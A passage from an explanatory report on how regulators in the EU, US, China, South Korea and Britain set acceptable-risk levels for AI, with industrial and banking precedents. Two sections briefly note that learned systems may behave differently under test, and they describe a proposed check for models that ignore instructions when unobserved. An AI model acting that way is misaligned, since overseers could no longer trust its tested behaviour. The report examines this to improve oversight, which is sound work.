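A rule on risk management alone would hardly have helped, since a firm willing to write this software would also have been willing to write a reassuring plan. Regulators needed data from cars on the road. The EU has since added road tests to its laboratory tests, starting with new car models in September 2017.

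The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because a learned system can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the test-detecting code deliberately. An assessor who uses only a published benchmark is in much the same position as the laboratory that tested Volkswagen's cars.

### Boeing and the delegated check

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's engineers did so for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. In both crashes, an automated feature called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

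Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore didn't stop Boeing from relying on one sensor. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know that MCAS could act at low speed.

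The employees who did the checking also had to keep working for the company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA had good reason to delegate. It could not employ enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft, and flying had become much safer over the decades in which it delegated such work. The weakness in this case was that nobody independent re-examined the assumption about pilots after the feature changed. In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. AI developers change their systems far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so an assessor of AI would need to know about each important change and have the power to reopen the assessment.

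### Should developers have to prove that AI is safe?

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on the developers of high-risk AI. A regulator would list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that their work stays below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

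The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power. If a developer doesn't understand part of its system, that counts against the developer. The evidence would cover the model's answers, internal workings and training, as well as the developer's security, safety culture and emergency preparations.

One suggested test starts with, say, 100 models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. Some of them have learned to ignore instructions when nobody seems to be watching, and the developer has to identify those by examining only the models' internal workings. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case that its model is safe.

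In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a performance rule for results that are very hard to measure. By the 3/p rule, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run even one trial to test whether releasing a model leads to a biological attack. The probability would have to come from expert judgement, and the developer would probably choose the experts.

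The illustrative levels also lack a denominator. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each developer each year, 20 developers at that limit would together create a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1 in 100 over 50 years. If it applies to each new model, the total risk depends on how often companies release models.

Developers can object that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban and would deprive people of the technology's benefits. Supporters can reply that a developer who can't rule out a catastrophe has a good reason not to release the product. That reply is persuasive for biological weapons, where a mistake could kill a great many people and nobody could reverse it, but less so for an economic shock, which also depends on governments and other companies.

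A regulator could apply the burden of proof without demanding a number for everything. A trial can measure how often a model gives usable help to testers who pose as weapon-makers, so the regulator could set a limit on that rate. For the steps between that help and an actual attack, it could require a written argument instead, and employ experts able to find its flaws.

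## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Before selling a system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show that it meets a list of requirements. Several of these concern performance, but none of the requirements gives a numerical value.

### Which systems are high-risk?

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. EU safety law requires an outside body to check certain products, such as lifts and many medical devices, before they are sold. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component in one, is high-risk. The eye tool is in this group because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device.

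Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. An annex to the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan.

A provider can exempt a system on this second list if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider makes that judgement itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

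The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on somebody therefore counts, but software that predicts busy floors to shorten the wait does not.

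### The duties that concern performance

Article 9 follows the usual risk management cycle. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce these risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls where appropriate, and give deployers information and training. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information.

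The risk that remains must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall risk matters because small risks add up. For example, twenty hazards that each blind one person in 200,000 together blind one in 10,000.

The European Commission's text requires the provider to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, and these must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". For the eye tool, the threshold could be "at most 1 in 100 missed", but it could also be "at most 1 in 20". Setting it in advance stops a provider from adopting whatever score its system gets, although the provider can still choose a lenient threshold. The article also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed. A developer could report no misses among 30 diseased patients, which is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 1 in 10.

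The provider also has a lot of control over what counts as good performance, because the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, and the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies. The Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limit this control by counting what the provider says in advertising as well as in the manual. A firm that promotes its tool for all adults therefore can't narrow the intended purpose by writing "not for patients with cataracts" in the small print.

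Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy to deployers. A clinic can make use of the declared figure only if it knows how the developer measured accuracy. Hospitals would have learned little from Epic's published AUC for its sepsis model, because the figure depended on billing codes. The Commission must encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help with this problem.

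Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for areas including design control, testing, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. Providers may scale these procedures to their size, as long as the AI system still complies with the Act. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, Articles 9 and 17 are management rules, while Article 15 looks like a performance rule that doesn't set a numerical threshold.

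Under Article 43, who checks that a system meets these requirements depends on its type. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider can do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Products covered by sector law go through their usual procedure, so the body that assesses the eye tool as a medical device also examines it against the AI Act. A program that rejects job applicants may affect as many people, but it can go on sale without any outside examination. If an authority discovers that a provider has breached its duties, it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

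A change to the system requires a new assessment if the provider didn't plan for it in the original one and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The eye tool's developer could state in advance that it will retrain the tool every three months on photographs from the same cameras, and release a new version only if it misses at most 1 in 100 cases in a fixed test. Those updates would not need a new assessment, but extending the tool to detect a second disease would.

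Finally, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for this plan. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. This makes sense for such varied products, although authorities will find it harder to compare providers that measure different things.

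### How harmonised standards fill the gaps

EU product law usually sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, to write those standards. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts each standard, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

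After that, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the product, but it has to show what is wrong. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may prove compliance another way, at its own expense and with less certainty about the result.

The harmonised standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, and the others were still in development.

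CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets requirements for how a provider governs and documents its work and controls a system from development to retirement. The standard supports compliance with Article 17, which concerns how the provider organises itself, so a firm could follow every clause and still sell an eye tool that misses 1 in 20 patients. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

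EN 18228, on risk management, relates more directly to how safe a system must be, but it is still a draft. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before asking the public for comments. The version for comment is dated May 2026, and the German consultation on CEN's draft closed on 11 November.

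The draft requires the provider's management to adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then sets criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, draws up a plan, tests the system, applies controls in order of preference and keeps a file of the results. CEN states that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act leaves those levels to providers and standards, so providers have to set them where the draft, the main standard on risk, does not.

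It makes sense that EN 18228 doesn't set levels, because it has to cover exam scoring, credit decisions and surgical robots, and no single number would suit them all. ISO 14971, the established risk management standard for medical devices, doesn't set levels either. But for many medical devices, an outside body reviews the manufacturer's criteria before sale. For most of the uses listed in the AI Act, no outside body does this, so a weak criterion may go unnoticed until somebody complains. Standards for particular uses could set firmer levels, which seems more promising than putting numbers into EN 18228.

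A complainant also told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that JTC 21 does not publish its minutes, a list of its members or the interests they represent, and that large technology companies dominate it. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency. The usual defence of technical committees, that they settle technical questions, is less reasonable for a standard on how to decide whether a risk to people's rights is acceptable than for one on file formats.

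### The 2026 amendment

The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The amendment sets these dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's recitals also give slow preparation by member states as a reason for the delay, since some had not yet set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. According to the recitals, without standards or guidance, providers would have faced much higher costs and authorities might have interpreted the same rule differently. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had already asked for a two-year pause.

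Civil society groups objected to the wider package of digital reforms as a retreat from existing protections. The EU's data protection authorities, in their joint opinion of January 2026, accepted that the Act was hard to implement but worried about how the delay would affect fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly. Both concerns seem fair. Providers couldn't use standards that didn't exist, but job applicants and borrowers, who did not cause the delay, lose 16 months of protection under these rules.

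The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft on quality management, is dated October 2025, and the final version became a harmonised standard a year later. At that pace, EN 18228 would be ready around May 2027, seven months before the first deadline. It could easily take longer, because the German comments arrived only in November and risk acceptability is more contentious than quality management.

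The rules for systems already on the market may have a larger effect than the delay. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly, all of the new duties apply.

This gives firms a reason to release a product early and then avoid changing it. Suppose a recruitment program enters the market in November 2027 and gradually becomes less accurate as job titles and qualifications change. Retraining might restore its accuracy, but if that counts as a significant change to the design, it would require the full risk management system and a conformity assessment. Safety law often exempts products already in use, but this suits lifts much better than learned software, which may need regular changes just to keep its original performance.

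### Products already under sector law

Manufacturers complained that they would have to prove the same thing under two laws. The amendment deals with this differently for different products.

Machinery is now mostly outside the AI Act. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement. The recitals call for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the actual level will depend on how the Commission words the new rules.

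Medical devices stay under the AI Act, so the eye tool's developer will have to comply with both the Act and medical device law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it can limit because sector law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not lower overall protection. A provider can combine its risk and quality procedures for the two laws, and by 1 August 2027 the Commission must give manufacturers guidelines on how to do so.

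The amendment also clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't automatically require an outside assessment. Some sector laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, including Articles 9 and 15. EN 18286 isn't enough because it covers only the provider's organisation.

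Where sector law requires an outside assessment, the bodies that already examine a product can also examine its AI if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin. This should reduce the risk of a queue for assessments, although a body with long experience with X-ray machines may still have few people who can judge a machine-learning model.

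### What compliance might cost

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems, nearly three times the earlier total. The two estimates may not cover the same work, and Mills's short news article is weak evidence for the later one.

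The burden depends heavily on sales. At €40,400, compliance costs about €400 per customer for a tool that 100 clinics buy, but over €13,000 for a recruitment program with three customers. Small firms therefore have the strongest argument for simpler paperwork. Under the original Act, they could already use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the amendment extends this to somewhat larger companies. The argument doesn't justify weaker reference levels, because a small firm's product can do as much harm as a large firm's.

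### How much residual risk is acceptable?

The dispute began with the 2021 proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this requirement is unworkable if authorities read it narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs and benefits. They also wanted guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

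The final text partly supports both sides. It requires design measures "as far as technically feasible", without mentioning cost. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, which could allow providers to take cost into account.

Suppose the developer of the eye tool could lower the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 125 by collecting photographs from many more hospitals, for £1 million a year. With 500 diseased patients a year, the tool would miss four instead of five. Since one in five missed patients goes blind, this would prevent one case of blindness every five years. If preventing each case is worth £200,000, the benefit is £40,000 a year. A strict reading requires the improvement because it is technically feasible, but a test of reasonableness almost certainly doesn't, because the cost is 25 times the benefit.

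Supporters of the strict reading can reply that only the provider knows what an improvement costs, and that it has an incentive to exaggerate. They can add that makers of medical devices must already reduce risks "as far as possible". However, EU device law explains that this phrase does not require a manufacturer to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Article 9 has no such explanation, so a developer who could prevent a few false alarms only by missing more disease would have to rely on common sense.

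CEN's draft may settle part of this in practice. It defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which need not include the latest research. A precaution that costs 25 times its benefit is unlikely to become general practice, so cost would indirectly affect what is required. But like other state-of-the-art rules, this one has the weakness that a provider in a young field can comply by being no worse than its competitors.

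Reasonableness seems the better rule where someone independent can check the provider's figures, as with the eye tool. The case for the stricter wording is stronger for systems that providers assess themselves, because it gives an authority better grounds to ask why a provider left out an obvious improvement. Authorities and courts will often ask this only after someone has been harmed, when the missing precaution looks more obvious than it did before. A provider will be much better able to answer if it set its criteria before testing and kept dated records of its reasons.

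### Is the Act really based on risk?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers supports regulating AI according to risk but argues that important parts of the Act don't do so. He objects that the Act concentrates on risks without properly weighing them against benefits. He also criticises its broad, predefined categories and the limited evidence behind them.

Even if the eye tool misses 5 in 100 patients, it is far better than no screening. But Article 9 requires the provider to judge only the remaining risk, not the benefit to patients whose sight the tool saves. Medical device law also requires benefits to be weighed, so the eye tool's assessors would consider them anyway. A system on the list of high-risk uses may not be covered by a second law with that requirement.

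The objection to categories is weaker, because a fixed list lets a firm find out easily and in advance which rules apply. The list will include some harmless recruitment programs and leave out some dangerous systems that nobody thought of, but classifying every system by its actual risk would require either an enormous regulator or trust in each provider's opinion of its own product. The Act also allows some adjustment, since providers can claim the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, and the Commission can amend the list after considering, among other things, a system's likely benefits.

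Ebers thinks the Commission can correct many of the problems through guidelines, standards and later changes. The narrower definition of a safety component and the power to remove overlapping duties move the Act in the direction he favours, but neither adds a weighing of benefits to Article 9.

### Levels for harm to fundamental rights

A limit on missed disease at least counts something that everyone agrees is bad. For fundamental rights, people disagree about what to count. Take a program that helps a bank decide on loans. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not:

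| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would not repay | 40 | 100 |
| Share of approved loans that go unpaid | 5% | 18% |

The error rates are equal, which is one common definition of fairness. Another requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups, and here they aren't. If the bank makes the rule stricter for group B until only 5% of that group's approved loans go unpaid, it will reject more people in the group who would have repaid. When the groups' repayment rates differ, no program that makes mistakes can satisfy both definitions. The Act doesn't specify which definition a provider should use, or how large a gap is acceptable.

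A low overall error rate can also hide discrimination, for example if the 1 in 100 applicants whom a program wrongly rejects are all disabled. EU equality law has no tolerable rate of direct discrimination. It may allow a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary, but a judge decides this from the circumstances rather than by applying a fixed threshold.

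Judging acceptability is not new, since courts have always balanced many rights against other interests. But courts hear from the person whose rights are at stake, while a provider filling in its own risk file may never meet anyone affected. The draft of EN 18228 includes an annex on setting criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is only guidance.

Numerical limits can still be useful as warnings. The bank's supplier could set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups, and stop and investigate whenever the program exceeds it. Staying within the limit wouldn't show that the program is lawful, and a rejected applicant could still challenge the decision.

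## How do the United States, China, South Korea and Britain regulate AI risk?

The EU makes providers show that a system meets a reference level of performance, and mostly lets them choose the level. Other governments differ in who sets the level, who checks whether systems meet it, and what happens to a system that falls below it. Of the United States, China, South Korea and Britain, only China has general AI rules that include pass marks.

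### America's voluntary framework

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. The nearest thing to a national method is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which any organisation may use or ignore. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 items in it. NIST groups them under four functions, and one item from each shows what the developer of the eye tool would have to do:

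- Govern covers policies and responsibilities. The developer finds out which laws apply to its AI and documents them, starting with those on medical devices and patient data.
- Map covers the system's purpose and surroundings. The developer records the limits of what the system knows, for example that it has never learned to recognise tumours.
- Measure covers testing. The developer demonstrates performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, which means the clinics' own cameras and patients.
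- Manage covers decisions. The developer and the clinic set up a way to switch the tool off if it stops performing as intended, and name the person who can do so.

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the right amount of risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law. As with other management rules, a developer can therefore follow the framework while setting a lenient limit. NIST does advise stopping work on a system whose risks are unacceptable, but the developer decides which risks are unacceptable.

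NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the introduction to the framework's online edition, the White House instructed NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework sets no reference levels of performance, so these removals will not change any, but a firm that uses the text as a checklist of harms may get a shorter list. In April 2026 NIST also published a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure.

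Recent American documents are confusing because federal agencies, under an executive order of September 2026, have begun to call AI "super intelligence". The term covers ordinary AI systems as well as future ones. NIST has renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

NIST also measures models itself. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the platform uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers can't see the data beforehand, they can't train their models to pass, which is an advantage over published benchmarks. Somebody must still decide which grade is good enough before it can serve as a reference level.

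### How a voluntary framework gains legal force

A customer can make the framework binding by writing it into a contract. If a hospital group requires its suppliers to follow NIST's framework, a developer who never tested the eye tool on the hospital's cameras has broken the contract, and the hospital can sue or refuse to pay. A careful buyer would also add the performance limit that the framework lacks, such as at most 1 miss in 100, because otherwise the supplier has promised only to follow a process.

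State laws can also reward firms for using it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses. A firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to firms that followed NIST's framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected the violation. (California, New York and Illinois have separate laws for the largest developers.)

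The Texas defence depends on the "latest version" of NIST's profile, so when NIST edits the profile, it changes what a firm has to do to defend itself, without any vote by the Texas legislature. A firm that keeps following the old text could lose the defence.

### How banks check their models

American banks have been managing the risk of faulty models for much longer than most AI developers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance letter SR 11-7, and another bank regulator, the OCC (2011), adopted the same text. Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which people who didn't build a model try to find its faults. They need the skill to spot a fault, a reason to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed.

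Validation, the formal check, has three parts. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year:

1. Conceptual soundness. The validator asks whether the design makes sense for its purpose. If the data come only from prosperous years, the model has never seen a recession.
2. Ongoing monitoring. The validator checks that the model still works as customers and markets change. In the 2011 guidance, as ModelOp, a software vendor, summarises it, this includes benchmarking, or comparing the model with an alternative. If an older model predicts 250 defaults among the same borrowers, somebody has to explain the gap.
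3. Outcomes analysis. At the end of the year the validator compares predictions with events. If 260 borrowers have defaulted, the error is 60, while luck alone would typically account for about 14.

The figure of 14 assumes that defaults are independent. But one factory closure can ruin hundreds of borrowers, so a sensible validator would allow for more variation before concluding that the model is at fault. Outcomes analysis also has the same gap as the eye tool's training data, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

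In April 2026 three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new text keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation, but it is looser. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review rather than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, which gives a bank more room to have a model reviewed by colleagues of the people who built it. Under the guidance, examiners won't criticise banks merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe.

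The guidance mentions "established performance thresholds", but the bank still sets these reference levels itself. When a model falls outside its threshold, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it.

This works fairly well because a bank loses money when it underestimates defaults. But the regulators define model risk as adverse *financial* consequences, which covers only some of the harm. When a model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, the bank loses a little interest, but the borrower may be unable to buy a house. Other laws, such as those on lending discrimination, have to protect the applicant.

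The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about both. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for them. It advises examiners to focus more on what a system is allowed to do than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts internal memos. Under the framework, a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the document doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks, so it gives examiners good questions to ask but little to enforce.

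### China's pass rates

In China, interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require a firm to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The provider assesses the service, or hires somebody to do it, and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can run its own tests. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed needs a simpler local registration. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

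The test is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, in force since November 2025. The catalogue entry for the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes it as "recommended". But the standard's introduction states that it supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignores it risks not getting permission to launch.

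| What the assessor tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| The same, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
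| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A provider must also reject any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. The 5% and 90% figures are in the standard's main text, while the marks for refusals and filtered training data are in an appendix of reference methods.

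China's list contains 31 risks. Eight concern political and public-order content, including calls to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include infringing copyright, endangering somebody's health and, for services such as medical advice, serious factual errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that a 2024 draft mainly targeted content the Communist Party finds objectionable. These requirements fully qualify as reference levels, but many of them measure compliance with state censorship, and a high score isn't evidence that a service is safe in the engineering sense.

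The pair of refusal marks is good test design. A model that refused every awkward question would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second, just as an eye tool that referred everyone would fail a limit on false alarms. A service has to answer some questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't block those subjects entirely.

The 90% mark is weaker than it looks because the assessor compares the score with it and makes no allowance for luck. A service whose true rate is 89% has about a 17% chance of scoring 90% or more on 1,000 hand-checked questions. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the assessor would need about 916 clean answers, not 900.

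The other reason is that all 31 risks count equally. The full bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 need to concern danger to health. A service that answered all 20 with dangerous advice would lose about one percentage point and could pass easily. A separate mark for each risk would prevent this, but 20 questions are far too few to support one. By the zero-failure rule, even a perfect score on 20 questions shows only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

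The standard addresses drift better than severity. Assessors must update the question banks at least once a month and the list of banned keywords at least once a week, and providers must reassess a service after any important update. If a service falls short after launch, the authorities can order the provider to correct it and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Alongside these rules, China has industry-wide guidance, the national AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes how the 2025 edition sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that a third edition, released on 14 September 2026, puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the level of risk. One of the experts who presented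 it described a system in which firms assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators inspect a sample.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it focuses on uses that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, which it calls "high-impact" AI. These include medical devices, hiring, loan decisions, transport and energy supply, so the eye tool would probably count. Its developer would have to run a risk management plan, explain the tool's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. A firm that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT.

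The Act sets no pass rate for any of this. The best-known number in its implementing rules is a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. Developers of models above it may have to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry. The threshold is not a reference level, because a model trained with twice as much computation as another may be more or less safe.

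Firms mostly check themselves. The Act urges them to get outside certification for high-impact systems but doesn't require it. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a firm to stop or correct it. A firm that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's maximum. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so an order to stop is a much stronger incentive than a fine.

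### Britain's existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law either. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five non-binding principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions) and asked existing regulators to apply them using their current powers.

The reference level therefore depends on the product. A warehouse robot falls under the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which asks whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The medicines and medical devices regulator covers the eye tool. A program that sorts job applications must meet data protection and equality law, while self-driving vehicles have their own law.

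Britain relies mainly on existing regulators to oversee AI. An inspector who has spent years on factory accidents will probably judge a warehouse robot better than a new AI agency would, and firms deal with a regulator they already know. This works less well for AI that belongs to no single sector. A general-purpose model can give medical, legal and financial advice in one conversation, and each regulator sees only its own part. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and can't keep a model off the market.

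The penalties come from existing law and can be severe. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine a firm up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a firm to stop using a system. In February 2024 it told Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The ICO objected that the company hadn't shown this was necessary when it could have used ID cards, so a more accurate scanner would not have met the objection.

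### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Firms in all four countries can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and examines a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

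A certificate would show that the eye tool's developer has an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibility to named staff, audits itself and follows up problems. This has some value for a clinic, because a firm with no such system is unlikely to notice drift.

The certificate wouldn't show how often the tool misses disease, because the auditor checks that the firm sets criteria and follows them, not that the criteria are strict. It also applies only to the part of the business in its scope, which may not include the product on sale. A clinic should ask to see both the scope and the trial report.

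### Has any of this changed what firms do?

China has the clearest evidence of regulatory activity. By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative services and registered another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures show that firms go through the process, but not how many services failed at first or whether they became safer. CSET, in its note on the final standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese firms compete so fiercely and replace their models so often. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledges that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

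British audits are smaller in scale but more detailed. In November 2024 the ICO reported on firms that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the firms accepted all of them at least in part. This is good evidence that an existing regulator can find faults in AI products and get firms to agree to changes. A second round of tests would be needed to show whether the tools then treated applicants more fairly.

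In January 2012, nine months after the SR 11-7 guidance was issued, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of one trading portfolio, and the reported risk fell by about half. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion, and American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million. JPMorgan had a validation process, but the traders wanted the new model quickly because they were exceeding their risk limit. The case shows why the guidance asks for reviewers with enough influence to reject a model, but it can't show that the guidance was useless, since nobody hears about the bad models that validators stopped.

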